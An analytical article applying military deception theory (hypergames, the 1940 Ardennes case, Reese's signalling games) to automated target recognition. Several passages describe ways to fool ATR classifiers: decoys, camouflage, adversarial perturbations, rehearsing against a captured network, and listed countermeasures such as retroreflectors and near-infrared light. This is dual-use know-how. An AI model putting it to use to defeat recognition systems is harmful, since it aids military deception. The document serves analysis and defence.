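# Hypergames and deception games: models of military deception applied to machine target recognition

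## Deception, target recognition and hypergames: the basic ideas

Military deception is the practice of misleading an enemy so that it acts to its own disadvantage. Since the 1970s, researchers have modelled it mathematically in two main ways. In hypergame theory, which the operational researcher Peter Bennett introduced in 1977, each side plays the game it believes it is in, and these games may differ. Signalling and zero-sum models start from a report that the enemy may have planted and give the conditions under which the receiver should act on it. These models were designed with human commanders and their staffs in mind. Automated target recognition (ATR) software, which detects and classifies military objects in sensor data, has since taken over some of the observation, and armies now hide vehicles from it and build decoys to fool it.

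### What counts as deception

Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a CIA-funded report from the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, defined deception as "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". They distinguished it from two narrower ideas, cover and lying. Cover is keeping a secret, by silence or by camouflage. Lying includes cover and adds a falsehood that draws attention away from the truth. Deception includes both and also requires the observer, the side that receives the falsehood, to believe it.

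The deceiver wants the observer to believe something false and to act on that belief in a way that benefits the deceiver. Daniel and colleagues measure a deception's success by the deceiver's gain, which is a much harder test than the common one of whether the observer believes it. If the enemy photographs a dummy gun, identifies it as a gun and then does nothing, the deceiver has gained very little.

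They also distinguish two variants. Ambiguity-increasing deception leaves the observer unsure what to believe, so it delays or spreads its forces thinly. Before the invasion of Sicily in 1943, the British, in Plan Barclay, threatened landings elsewhere in the Mediterranean and twice pretended to postpone them. Later German testimony suggests confusion about both the place and the date. Misleading deception makes the observer confident of one wrong answer. In 1941 Germany could not hide its build-up on the Soviet border, so it passed the troops off as part of an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain. Stalin ended up, in the historian Barton Whaley's words, "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong", expecting an ultimatum before any attack.

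Misleading the enemy gives the deceiver a greater advantage than confusing them, but it rarely works fully, because a prudent commander keeps something back for the other possibilities. Deceptions meant to mislead therefore tend to end up only confusing the enemy. The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) uses the same two types and warns that misleading deception is harder to plan, because the planner needs to know a great deal about how the enemy gathers and processes information.

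Most physical means of deception are old. A decoy is a false object made to look real, and camouflage makes a real object hard to recognise. A feint is a move that suggests a false intention. In American doctrine, a feint involves contact with the enemy, whereas a demonstration is a show of force without contact.

### Messages through guarded channels

William Reese, another contributor to the 1980 report, tried to describe the mechanics of deception using the standard diagram of communications engineering, in which a message passes from a source through an encoder, a channel and a decoder to a destination. In a deception the source is a commander who wants the enemy to believe, say, that an attack will come in the north. Planners first break this message into what Reese calls indicators ("tanks are massing in the north", "no tanks are massing in the south"). They then turn the indicators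 into things that a camera can record: dummy tanks and track marks in the north, nets over the real tanks in the south. The enemy works in the opposite direction. A photo interpreter turns images into a report of tanks, and analysts combine that report with others into a forecast. Reese uses the term "inverted signal" for a signal whose true meaning is the opposite of its apparent one, such as a dummy tank.

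Reese uses the term "channel guardian" for whoever monitors a channel and decides whether its signals are genuine. A guardian compares a signal with earlier ones on the same channel and with signals that the deceiver does not control, and looks for small errors that reveal tampering. Reese expected guardians to care much more about the details of an indicator than about its implications. For example, a photo interpreter would notice that a tank casts the wrong shadow but leave others to ask why tanks would be in that valley.

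Reese recognised a weakness in the analogy with radio. An engineer can design transmitter and receiver together, but a deceiver designs only the encoder and has to predict the decoder, which in Reese's cases was an enemy organisation with its own habits and internal politics. He thought deception could still work if the observer handles information in stable, well-known ways, or if the deceiver has feedback on how the observer has reacted. The Allies in the Second World War had excellent feedback from Ultra, their intelligence from decrypted enemy messages.

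The easiest deception is what the British scientist R. V. Jones called a telephone hoax. A single channel carries only what the hoaxer puts on it, and the person at the other end is both guardian and victim. Each extra channel makes more work for the deceiver. A channel the deceiver does not know about is worse, since it may reveal the whole plan and let the observer use the deception against the deceiver.

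### From an image to a decision

An ATR system does the work of Reese's photo interpreter, and in some weapons it does much more. One long-studied branch uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images from radar echoes and so works in darkness and nearly all weather. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classic three-stage design to Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, in 1993. Pre-screening discards the areas of a large scene that obviously contain nothing of interest. Discrimination separates real objects in the remaining patches from false alarms caused by natural clutter. Classification then assigns each surviving object a category or a specific model.

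A common method for the first sweep compares the brightness of each point with that of its surroundings and adjusts the detection threshold to keep the false-alarm rate constant. This rate is the share of patches without a target that are wrongly flagged. When targets are rare, even a low rate can produce as many false alarms as there are targets. If ten of a scene's 10,000 patches contain vehicles, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about ten false alarms, even without enemy decoys.

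The classifier today is usually a neural network. In *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) it appears as two functions, one applied after the other:

X = F_fea(I), Y = F_reg(X)

Here I is the image, X is a set of features, and Y is the decision. The features are numbers that the network learned during training to compute from images, and engineers often cannot say what they represent. The step from features to decision is easier to inspect.

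A target recognition system typically outputs a label with a confidence score. In the common design, the scores for all known classes add up to one. A network trained on ten types of vehicle therefore divides the full score among those ten even if the object is an eleventh type or a plywood copy, unless its designers have added some way to reject the input. Engineers call such an input out of distribution because it is unlike the examples the network was trained on, and a high score for it is not evidence that the label is correct.

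Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyse a policy that uses two thresholds to turn the score into a decision. The system automatically accepts cases above the upper threshold, automatically rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. Widening the middle band improves accuracy, with diminishing returns, but requires more human review. The intended uses include fraud detection and medical triage. If a military target recognition system used the same policy, ambiguity-increasing deception would push scores into the middle band and use up the reviewers' time. Misleading deception would have to push a score past one of the thresholds, and if it did, no person would review the case.

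How much a person still decides varies from weapon to weapon. The policy of the U.S. Department of Defense requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, sets out the three categories behind that phrase:

| Category | Who selects the target | Example |
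|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects a target or a specific group of targets | Anduril's Altius drones, as users have reportedly fielded them |
| Operator-supervised | The weapon, while an operator watches and can intervene | The same drones, as Anduril has marketed them |
| Autonomous | The weapon, with no further human action after activation | Russia's V2U munition, according to Ukrainian intelligence |

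The Altius appears twice because its category depends on how an army chooses to use it as well as on what it can do. The boundaries may also change, because a White House memorandum had just given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive that contains them.

In the U.S. Army's manual on deception, the object of a deception is normally an enemy decision maker with the authority to order the action the deceiver wants, and sensors are only conduits to that person. This description still fits a semi-autonomous weapon, because an operator looks at the software's output and decides. In a fully autonomous weapon, the software that labels the image also triggers the attack, so it is both conduit and decision maker. This resembles Jones's telephone hoax, except that a drone's camera also records a landscape the deceiver does not control.

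Such a decoder is in one way easier to predict than a staff. Between updates, a trained network computes the same function every time, while a staff can grow tired or suspicious. This is the stable habit that Reese was looking for. A deceiver who captures a copy of the network, or trains a similar one, can rehearse against it. Zhou and colleagues list adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that an attacker computes to alter the output, among the known weaknesses of radar ATR.

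A fixed function can still give erratic results in the field. In radar images, a fairly small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echoes, and networks that do well under standard test conditions often do worse when the angle, the sensor or the vehicle's configuration changes. Camouflage is another such change, so this fragility often helps the side that is hiding. It hinders a side that needs a decoy to pass as a tank from every direction.

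Armies are interested in both using automatic target recognition (ATR) and defeating it. In 2021 an inquirer who was developing ATR also asked a U.S. defence information centre how to defeat an enemy's system. *Techniques to Camouflage and Deceive AI/ML or Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield* (Piner and Motes, 2021) lists flooding the light source, near-infrared light, retroreflectors, masking and specially made images among the options.

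### Games, and games that players misread

Game theory deals with choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. Reese's introductory example was matching pennies. Players A and B each lay down a coin. If the coins match, A wins a penny from B; if they differ, B wins a penny from A. A payoff matrix lists the results, here as A's winnings:

| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
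| **A plays heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **A plays tails** | −1 | +1 |

B's winnings are A's with the signs reversed, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player gains only what the other loses. A best reply is the choice that wins a player the most against a given choice by the opponent. A's best reply to heads is heads, and B's is tails. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player can gain by switching alone. In symbols, (a\*, b\*) is an equilibrium if A's winnings u_A satisfy u_A(a\*, b\*) ≥ u_A(a, b\*) for every choice a open to A, and the corresponding condition holds for B. None of the four cells is an equilibrium, because in each of them one player would gain by switching.

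The solution is a mixed strategy, a rule for choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If A plays heads with probability p, A's average winnings are 2p − 1 when B plays heads and 1 − 2p when B plays tails. At p = 0.6, B can win an average of a fifth of a penny per round by always playing tails. Only p = ½ prevents B from winning on average. The same reasoning applies to B, so in equilibrium both players choose heads half the time and the average gain is zero. The matrix also describes a launcher hiding in one of two woods and a drone with enough fuel to search only one.

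This calculation takes for granted that both players know the matrix. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, point out that real conflicts often violate that assumption, and a deceiver tries to violate it on purpose. A hypergame does without it. Formally it is a set of perceptual games, one for each player:

H = (N, {G_i}), with G_i = (N_i, A_i, R_i)

N is the set of players, and G_i is the game that player i believes is being played. N_i contains the players that i thinks are involved, A_i contains the combinations of actions that i thinks are possible, and R_i contains the preferences that i attributes to every player, including itself. A player can be wrong about any of these. Hypergame analysts mostly rank outcomes rather than assign them numerical values, because it is hard to justify a number for something like the loss of a city.

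*Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015) describes several levels of hypergame. At level 0 all players see the same game, and ordinary game theory applies. At level 1 their views differ and nobody knows it, as when an observer makes a mistake that no one has noticed. With two players, H¹ = {G₁, G₂}. At level 2 at least one player knows that the views differ, as the deceiver does when a planned deception works. Each player i then has its own hypergame H_i, made up of its own game and the game it attributes to the other, and H² = {H₁, H₂}. Analysts can add higher levels, in which one player knows that another knows, but they seldom gain much by it.

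Trencsenyi and colleagues illustrate the idea with rock-paper-scissors, in which Agent 1 knows all three moves and Agent 2 does not know that Scissors exists. They compare this gap in knowledge to the one in Bennett and Dando's 1979 study of the fall of France. Their printed ranking for Agent 2 puts ties above both winning and losing, which overlooks that Paper still beats Rock. Under the usual rules, Paper beats Rock in Agent 2's perceptual game, and each move ties with itself. Paper is therefore the best reply to either move, so Agent 2 always plays it and expects a tie at worst.

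At level 1, Agent 1 assumes that Agent 2 knows the full game and therefore plays each move a third of the time. Against constant Paper, it loses, ties and wins equally often, for an average score of zero. Agent 2's ignorance doesn't lower its own average score, but in one round out of three it loses to a move it didn't know existed, which hypergame theorists call strategic surprise. At level 2, Agent 1 knows which move Agent 2 is missing and can exploit that ignorance by playing Scissors, which wins every round, at least until Agent 2 draws a conclusion from losing.

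If neither player has heard of Scissors, both play Paper and tie indefinitely, and the results give them no reason to suspect that a better move exists. In a misperceived equilibrium like this one, each side thinks its choice is its best reply, but at least one side thinks so only because it misunderstands the game.

### Signals, and who receives them

In a signalling game, one player knows something the other does not, such as whether an object is a real launcher or a decoy. The informed player sends a signal, here the object's appearance. The uninformed player sees the signal, revises its estimate of the truth and acts. Both players' payoffs depend on the truth and on that action. If the signal is the same for real and false objects, the outcome is called pooling, and the signal gives the uninformed player no information. For example, if a deceiver has 20 launchers and 30 decoys that look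 alike, the observer would put the chance that a given object is real at 40% both before and after looking. Kovach and colleagues describe a model of this kind in which a defender with three units and two sites to protect can make all the attacker's sensor data useless.

Reese's pennies example leads to the same conclusion. If A announces "heads" before a round, A should lie half the time, at random, and B should ignore the announcement unless B has good reason to think A lies in some pattern.

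In the standard signalling game, the observer knows that decoys exist and roughly how common they are, but cannot tell which objects are decoys. In a hypergame, the observer may not consider the possibility of decoys at all. A commander can start to account for decoys after wasting a single missile on one, but a classifier with no decoy class cannot do so until someone retrains it or changes the system around it.

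Kovach and colleagues nevertheless hold that human, mechanical and artificial-intelligence players are interchangeable in hypergame models. They are right about the notation, since a perceptual game needs only players, actions and a ranking of outcomes, whoever or whatever supplies them. But a given machine may not supply them. A network that sorts images has labels and scores, while the preferences about what happens next belong to the people who set its thresholds or wrote its rules of engagement. A commander who suspects a trap can wait or send someone for a second look, but a classifier on its own has no such option unless its designers built one in. Hypergame models assume that the observer has a view of the game, preferences, best replies and often the ability to learn from a surprise. Which of these assumptions also hold for a deceived classifier?

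## The fall of France in 1940 as two different games

The French high command of 1940 had everything that hypergame models assume an observer has. Its defeat was one of the first real conflicts that hypergame theorists analysed, and it is still their standard example. It is also a human case that can be compared with a deceived classifier.

Peter Bennett proposed hypergames in 1977 to drop the assumption that all players know the whole game. *HYPANT* (Brumley, 2003), a thesis on hypergame software, describes this assumption as the main limitation of ordinary game theory. It makes a surprise attack hard to describe, because a victim who knew the whole game would have seen the attack in it. Giving each player a separate game allows analysts to model stratagem and deception "more directly", according to *Hypergame Analysis, Part 1* (2010). Analysts also need not call the loser irrational, because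 a choice that looks absurd in one game may be the best reply in another.

### Two tables for one campaign

In 1979 Bennett and Malcolm Dando applied the idea to the German attack of May 1940. Germany could enter France across the Belgian plain in the north, assault the Maginot Line (the fortifications along the Franco-German border) in the south, or go between them through the wooded hills of the Ardennes. France could concentrate its forces against any one of these three attacks. On Bennett and Dando's account, the French considered only the northern and southern routes.

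Kovach (2016), in *A Temporal Framework for Hypergame Analysis of Cyber Physical Systems*, reprints the two matrices. The first number in each cell is Germany's and the second is France's, and higher is better. Kovach's matrices identify the options only by letters, but the ranking leaves little doubt about which is which, since a frontal assault on the Maginot Line has to be Germany's weakest attack. This is the French perceptual game:

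| | France concentrates on the Maginot Line | France concentrates in the north |
|---|---|---|
| **Germany attacks the Maginot Line** | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **Germany attacks through Belgium** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |

Germany does better by attacking through Belgium whatever France does (4 against 1 if the French are in the south, 3 against 2 if they are in the north), so a French planner should expect the attack there. Against that attack, France gets 2 by concentrating in the north and 1 by staying on the Maginot Line, so it should go north. The resulting cell (3, 2) is a Nash equilibrium, though a poor result for France.

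The German game has one more row and one more column:

| | France concentrates on the Maginot Line | France concentrates in the north | France concentrates in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany attacks the Maginot Line** | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Germany attacks through Belgium** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| **Germany attacks through the Ardennes** | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |

The numbers in every cell add up to five, so the two sides rank the outcomes in opposite orders. Germany expects the French to go north, so it compares its payoffs in the middle column, which are 2, 3 and 5. It attacks through the Ardennes and gets its best outcome of the nine, which is France's worst. In the real campaign, the best French and British divisions advanced into Belgium. Cranfield University's *The Art of Organisational Resilience* recounts that German troops crossed the Meuse, the river beyond the Ardennes,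 after only three days. The Allied front collapsed.

The French choice is correct in the small table but disastrous in the large one. If France had seen the large table, it would have concentrated in the centre. Germany's best reply would then have been Belgium, giving (3, 2), the result France had expected. France ended up two points worse off because its table lacked one row.

In the large table, choosing the centre or the north gives France the same result against an attack on the Maginot Line or through Belgium, and the centre is better against an attack through the Ardennes. The tie makes the French mistake look easier to avoid than it was. Divisions waiting in the Ardennes cannot also fight in Belgium, so a more realistic table would make the centre worse than the north against an attack through Belgium.

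### What Germany had to know

The disaster required a level 2 hypergame, in which Germany knew what the French had left out of their table. If Germany had assumed that the French saw all three routes, it would have chosen Belgium, its equilibrium choice in the large table, because a French army in the centre would hold an Ardennes attack to a payoff of 2. The German attack would then have met the French army in Belgium, and France would have had no reason to suspect that its table was incomplete.

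How sure did Germany have to be? Russell Vane, who recast hypergame theory in a dissertation of 2000, introduced a number g for a player's fear of being outguessed. Kovach and colleagues give the formula, which with W for the plan's worst outcome reads:

HEU = EU − (EU − W) × g

EU is the plan's expected value if the player has read the opponent correctly, and HEU is its value after allowing for the fear of being outguessed. For the Ardennes plan, EU is 5 and W is 2, so the plan is worth 5 − 3g. The Belgian plan is worth 3 whether or not the French have guessed it, so the Ardennes plan is better as long as g is below two thirds. The exact threshold means little, because the calculation treats ranks as amounts, which hypergame analysts usually avoid. But it does show that the plan was a gamble on what the French expected, and that Germany could have a good deal of doubt about this and still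 prefer it.

A side that tries to deceive an ATR system takes a similar gamble. An object that the enemy's software cannot identify is useful to a deceiver who knows about this weakness, but if the deceiver does not know, the weakness may have no effect for years.

### Ways to misread a game

The conflict analysts Fraser and Hipel, whom Brumley cites, sort a player's errors by whether they concern preferences, options or players. Trencsenyi and colleagues sort them by how the player gets a part of the game wrong. A player underperceives it by leaving out something real, overperceives it by including something that is not there, and misperceives it by getting it wrong in any other way.

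The French table is the classic example of a missing option. It lacks a German row for an attack through the Ardennes and a French column for defending against one, because a planner who does not expect the attack has no reason to list a defence. The equivalent fault in an ATR system is a class missing from its labels. The software assigns the object to another class, and nobody has written a rule for responding to the real one. The missing option may also be a new appearance for a familiar object, as with the striped Russian trucks of 2026, if the training images included no trucks painted that way.

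An option that does not exist can also mislead a player. Suppose German tanks could not have crossed the Ardennes but the French believed they could. France would have put its army in the centre, Germany would have attacked through Belgium, and France would still have got 2. The false belief does no harm in this matrix only because of the suspicious tie between the two French columns. If guarding the centre lowered France's payoff, as it realistically would, France would have taken that loss for no benefit. An ATR system has the same fault if its label list includes a vehicle that the enemy has retired or never sent to that front. The network still gives this label part of its score, sometimes the largest part, so it will label some real trucks as, say, missile launchers. If launchers are high on the target list, these trucks will draw fire away from the enemy's other equipment, even if the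 enemy has built no decoys.

Mistakes about the enemy's preferences are harder to find in a classifier, because a network that only names objects doesn't model what the enemy wants. People build those assumptions into the system around it, for instance in a list that ranks targets. If the list puts tanks first and the enemy's offensive depends on fuel lorries, the software can label every vehicle correctly and still direct the weapons to the wrong ones, an error that retraining the network would not fix.

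Fraser and Hipel's remaining error, leaving out a player, may fit classifiers best. Standard training treats images as samples from a fixed world and adjusts the network to do well on similar ones. The French table included Germany as a player, but standard training doesn't represent anyone who has seen the network, or one like it, and is arranging the next image accordingly.

These categories overlap. Kovach reports that the Germans expected the French to disregard an attack through the Ardennes because the French thought they could stop one there. If so, the French knew about the option but misjudged its value to Germany. Bennett and Dando model this as a missing row, but an analyst could equally keep the row and fill it with low German payoffs. If guarding the centre has any drawback, the French army goes north in both versions.

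### Can such a model fit anything?

With that freedom, an analyst who knows the outcome of any conflict can write a matrix for each side in which its actual choice comes out best. So the fact that Bennett and Dando's tables fit the events of 1940 well is not evidence that the tables are right. Evidence has to come from other sources, such as plans, war games and correspondence from before the attack that show which routes each staff had considered.

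A study of the Suez crisis, which Kovach also summarises, shows how much freedom the method leaves the analyst. The study models February 1956, when Egypt was negotiating with Britain and the United States over a loan for the Aswan High Dam. The Western side did not consider that Egypt might nationalise the Suez Canal. The model has three equilibria. In one, Egypt accepts the original loan. The other two contain Egypt's secret plan to seek a Russian loan and, failing that, to take the canal. Egypt did take the canal, and the analysts explain that it did not accept the loan because it waited for better terms until the offer had gone. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from outside the model, and they could have told a similar story if Egypt had accepted the loan.

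Trencsenyi and colleagues' April 2026 survey of the literature largely confirms the complaint about hindsight. Early applications were all retrospective or hypothetical, and none showed a decision maker benefiting from the theory in real time. Bennett and Vane both attempted "live" analyses. For Bennett's, published in 1981, staff of a British shipping company invited the analysts in during a slump in the industry. According to Kovach and colleagues, the analysis helped show how countries were keeping their shipbuilders going, with Japan, for example, using profitable industries to support unprofitable ones. Kovach and colleagues mention no forecast that later came true.

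More recent work doesn't settle the matter. Researchers now often write the model down before play begins, but the play mostly takes place in a simulator that they also built. In their survey, Trencsenyi and colleagues started from 380 search results and found 123 works that actually used hypergames. In 74 of these, the model served only an outside analyst or had no effect on what any player did. In the other 49, it could guide an agent's behaviour. They class 12 of those 49 as experimental and 15 as practical, where "practical" means tested in realistic simulations or in settings inspired by real life. Nine of the 15 practical works use a simplified version of the theory.

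The objection is right about prediction, but the 1940 model does show precisely which beliefs had to be wrong for sensible officers to make that choice. A historian can check this against the archives.

Nobody has a complete list of the attacks that the French staff could imagine in April 1940, so the analyst has to infer one from documents and from the result. The check is easier with a classifier, because a target recognition system's labels exist as a file before anyone tries to deceive it. Its owner can therefore write down the software's side of the hypergame in advance and predict which objects it will mislabel. The enemy would benefit more from the same prediction, but usually has to guess what the labels are.

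### The same story as a Bayesian game

Another objection is that game theory had already solved the problem ten years before Bennett. John Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III* (1967) analysed players who are unsure about one another's payoffs, strategies or information. Each player assigns probabilities to the possibilities. Harsanyi turned each possible outlook into a "type" of player, so everyone knows the list of types but not which type the opponent is.

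Sasaki and Kijima (2012), in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, give a recipe that converts any simple hypergame, meaning one in which each player takes its own game to be common knowledge, into a game of Harsanyi's kind. Every player's table receives every option that appears in anybody's table. If a player did not originally recognise an option, its table now says that whoever uses the option gets minus infinity, while the other side gets some fixed number c. Applied to 1940, the recipe gives this French table:

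| | Maginot Line | North | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany attacks the Maginot Line** | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | c, −∞ |
| **Germany attacks through Belgium** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | c, −∞ |
| **Germany attacks through the Ardennes** | −∞, c | −∞, c | −∞, −∞ |

The French can now see the Ardennes attack, but they regard it as so bad for Germany that they give it no probability. The equilibrium is still Belgium against north. Sasaki and Kijima prove in general that if each player in the hypergame makes a choice that belongs to a Nash equilibrium of its own table, the converted game has a matching equilibrium, and that the reverse is also true. The model reproduces what actually happened only if the Germans also know that the French table is the small one. *Hierarchical Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2016) extends the comparison to players who have views about each other's views.

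Kovach disputes the claim that the recipe works for any hypergame. One of his objections, that a Bayesian game needs probabilities a hypergame does not supply, fails because the recipe uses only probabilities of one and zero, which can be read directly off the hypergame. His stronger objections are ones that Sasaki and Kijima concede. Their proofs cover two kinds of equilibrium and may not extend to others, and their assumption that all players see a common list of possibilities is often hard to accept.

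The bottom row of the converted table shows the problem with that assumption. If Germany attacks through the Ardennes, France gets c on the Maginot Line, c in the north and minus infinity in the centre. The Maginot Line and the north are therefore equally good, and the centre is the worst of the three, although it is France's best position against this attack in the German game. The problem also appears with Sasaki and Kijima's other kind of equilibrium, in which each side's choice is a best reply to what the other really does. The original hypergame has no such equilibrium, because the French game assigns no value to an Ardennes attack. The converted game has exactly one, which is the historical disaster, with the French army in Belgium and German tanks on the Meuse. Under the converted table's payoffs, France could not have done better against that attack.

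Zero probability also prevents learning. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an Ardennes attack (A) after a report (R) as:

P(A | R) = P(R | A) × P(A) / P(R)

Suppose a sighting of tank columns in the Ardennes is 50 times as likely if the main attack is coming that way as it is otherwise. A staff that gave such an attack a 1% chance should raise its estimate to about 34% after one report and to about 96% after a second, independent one. If the staff had started at zero, no number of reports would raise its estimate, because each report multiplies odds that are already zero.

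People do not have to obey the rule. Sasaki and Kijima describe a player who sees an unforeseen move, thinks "I didn't think of that!" and draws up a new game, in which the move may now look very good for the opponent. The converted table does not contain that new game, since it gives the move a value of minus infinity. Sasaki (2014), in *Subjective Rationalizability in Hypergames*, concludes that the Bayesian version requires players to be aware of every relevant possibility, whereas hypergames can represent unawareness directly. But a hypergame does not show whether a player has dismissed an option or never thought of it, so it does not predict how the player will react to the surprise. A staff that had dismissed the Ardennes route needed only to change an estimate, while one that had never considered it also needed a new plan. Vane's version of the theory partly helps an analyst by keeping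 every option in the full table, even at zero probability, so that the analyst, at least, does not lose sight of it.

Brumley reports Bennett's reply to Harsanyi, that people in a conflict do not use Bayesian calculations to work out their opponents' preferences. This is a fair point about generals, but it applies less to a classifier, which usually does divide a fixed total score among a fixed list of classes. An object missing from the list has no score that further images could raise. The classifier's designers can reserve some probability for "none of these", as a careful staff might have reserved some for an attack it had not thought of. But to update that probability with Bayes' rule, they would have to say how likely a given image is if the object is something they have never seen, and they have no examples from which to estimate this.

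## A commander told where the tanks are: signals that may be false

A planner who trusted the French table of 1940 could have ignored every report about German intentions, true or planted, because Belgium was Germany's better attack in any case. More often the enemy has two good options, and a report of which one it has chosen is very valuable if the commander can trust it. William Reese modelled this situation in the 1980 collection by Daniel and colleagues.

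In Reese's example, a Green army is advancing on a weaker Purple army and can attack through either of two valleys, Eastside or Westside. If Purple splits its troops between the valleys, it will almost certainly lose. If it concentrates them in the right valley, it has a chance. Purple's reconnaissance then reports that Green tanks are massing on Eastside. The tanks may be real, or they may be dummies meant to hide an attack through Westside. Both commanders know all the options and what each outcome is worth, so Purple's only problem is that it does not know whether the report is true.

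### Believe the report or set an ambush

Purple can believe the report and defend Eastside, or treat it as an inverted signal and prepare an ambush on Westside. Reese first gave each of the four outcomes its own value, then simplified them to a single number, s, the value of surprise. An ordinary defence against an expected attack is worth 1 to Purple, and whichever side surprises the other gains s. The table shows Purple's payoffs, and Green's are the same with the signs reversed.

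| | The report is true | The report is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Purple believes it and defends Eastside** | 1 | −s |
| **Purple disbelieves it and sets an ambush on Westside** | −s | s |

When s = 1, this game is matching pennies. Reese thought of s as something like the exchange ratio in the battle that follows, and his historical data suggested a range of about 3 to 5.

No fixed habit is safe for either side. With s = 3, a commander who always believes such reports loses 3 every time to an enemy who always lies, and one who never believes them loses 3 every time to an enemy who always tells the truth. Suppose instead that Green sends a true report with probability q. Purple's average results are then:

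Believing: q − s(1 − q)

Disbelieving: −sq + s(1 − q)

If one of these is larger than the other, Purple can exploit the difference. Green therefore chooses the q that makes them equal:

q = 2s / (1 + 3s)

The matrix is symmetric, so Purple should believe the report with the same probability. Putting q back into either line gives the value of the game to Purple:

V = −s(s − 1) / (1 + 3s)

For s = 3, Green tells the truth 60% of the time and Purple loses 0.6 on average. For s = 5, Green tells the truth 62.5% of the time and Purple loses 1.25. (The scanned report seems to print 1.58 here, which does not follow from Reese's own formula.)

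Purple's reconnaissance is right 60% of the time, but it still doesn't help. With s = 3, Purple's expected payoff is −0.6 whether it believes the report (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3) or disbelieves it (−0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 3). An intelligence staff that grades sources only by how often they are correct would rate this one as acceptable. Green can send mostly true reports and still come out ahead because it gains three times as much when Purple believes a lie as it loses when Purple believes the truth. If Green could never lie, Purple would defend the right valley and gain 1 every time. The ability to lie is therefore worth 1.6 to Green, although Green lies only 40% of the time.

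Purple does better if a failed lie hurts Green more. Reese tried making an ambush worth twice the ordinary value of surprise. With s = 3, Green then lies only 4 times in 13, and Purple's average loss falls to about 0.23. By the same arithmetic, Purple breaks even only when an ambush is worth s², or 9, times as much as an ordinary defence.

### What feedback is worth to the deceiver

Now suppose Green can find out before attacking how Purple has reacted. If Purple's troops are lying in ambush on Westside, Green no longer walks into the trap, and the fight there becomes an ordinary one. Reese models this by changing the bottom right cell from s to 1. Green then lies exactly half the time, and the value to Purple becomes:

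V = −(s − 1) / 2

For s = 3, Purple's average loss rises from 0.6 to 1. Reese suspected that even this understated Purple's loss, because a Green commander who knows where the ambush is might do better than fight an ordinary battle there.

Few armies have a source of feedback like Ultra. Reese suggests watching where the enemy points its sensors next, since an observer looks for more information about the things it has taken seriously. In the same collection, Paul Moose describes what he calls "probing the channel", in which the deceiver does something visible, sees how the enemy responds, and infers from the response what the enemy must have seen. When responses vary a lot, the deceiver needs many probes, and the enemy's habits have to stay the same until the probing is finished. Moose therefore expected the method to work in peacetime or in a long, stable conflict and to fail in a crisis.

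Two later studies fit Reese's result. *Deception in Game Theory* (Davis, 2016), a survey from the U.S. Air Force Institute of Technology, describes a model by Castanon and colleagues in which an aircraft patrols above a mobile missile launcher. The launcher's crew can send out decoy vehicles to draw the aircraft away. The decoys give the crew a large advantage if it can observe the aircraft's past decisions, and none otherwise. This is probably because drawing the aircraft away helps the crew only if it knows the aircraft has gone.

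In an experiment by Wagner and Arkin, also in Davis, one robot hid from another and knocked over marker pens to lay a false trail. The trick worked 78% of the time when the hiding robot knew nothing about the seeker's sensors, which were simulated, and 95% of the time when it knew them fully. Knowing the sensors therefore helped in this setting but wasn't necessary. The hiding robot had this knowledge in advance, which is a little different from Reese's feedback.

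### Waiting for a second report

A real commander has a third option, which is to do nothing yet. Reese adds it with one more number, p, the probability that the truth comes out in time for Purple to act on it. If it does, Purple gets 1 against an honest Green and s against a lying one. If it does not, Green achieves surprise and Purple gets −s. The new row is:

| | The report is true | The report is false |
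|---|---|---|
| **Purple waits** | p(1 + s) − s | (2p − 1)s |

At p = ½ this row is the average of the other two. Waiting then gives Purple the same result as tossing a coin between believing and disbelieving, because the coin also picks the right valley half the time. When p is below ½, waiting is worse than the coin whatever Green does, so Purple should never wait and the original solution still holds.

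Above ½, Purple stops setting ambushes on suspicion and divides its choices between believing at once and waiting. To find Green's new mix, set the average results of those two choices equal:

q = 2ps / (1 + s + ps − p)

The value to Purple is then:

V = s[p(3 + s) − (1 + s)] / (1 + s + ps − p)

The bracket in the numerator changes sign at p = (1 + s)/(3 + s). Above that point the game favours Purple. The threshold is ⅔ for s = 3 and ¾ for s = 5, so the more surprise is worth, the better Purple's chance of learning the truth has to be. For s = 3 the solution runs as follows:

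| Chance of learning the truth in time | Green lies | Purple believes at once | Purple waits | Purple's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | 40% | 60% (otherwise sets an ambush) | Never | −0.60 |
| Just above ½ | 40% | 20% | 80% | −0.60 |
| ⅔ | 25% | 25% | 75% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 14% | 29% | 71% | +0.43 |
| 0.9 | 7% | 31% | 69% | +0.72 |

Oddly, Purple waits less often when it has a better chance of learning the truth. Reese explains that Green also knows this chance, p, and lies less when it expects to be exposed. The original report is then more credible, so Purple can more often act on it immediately. Reese admits that the jump at ½ is partly an artefact of these particular payoffs, but the general pattern should hold for similar games.

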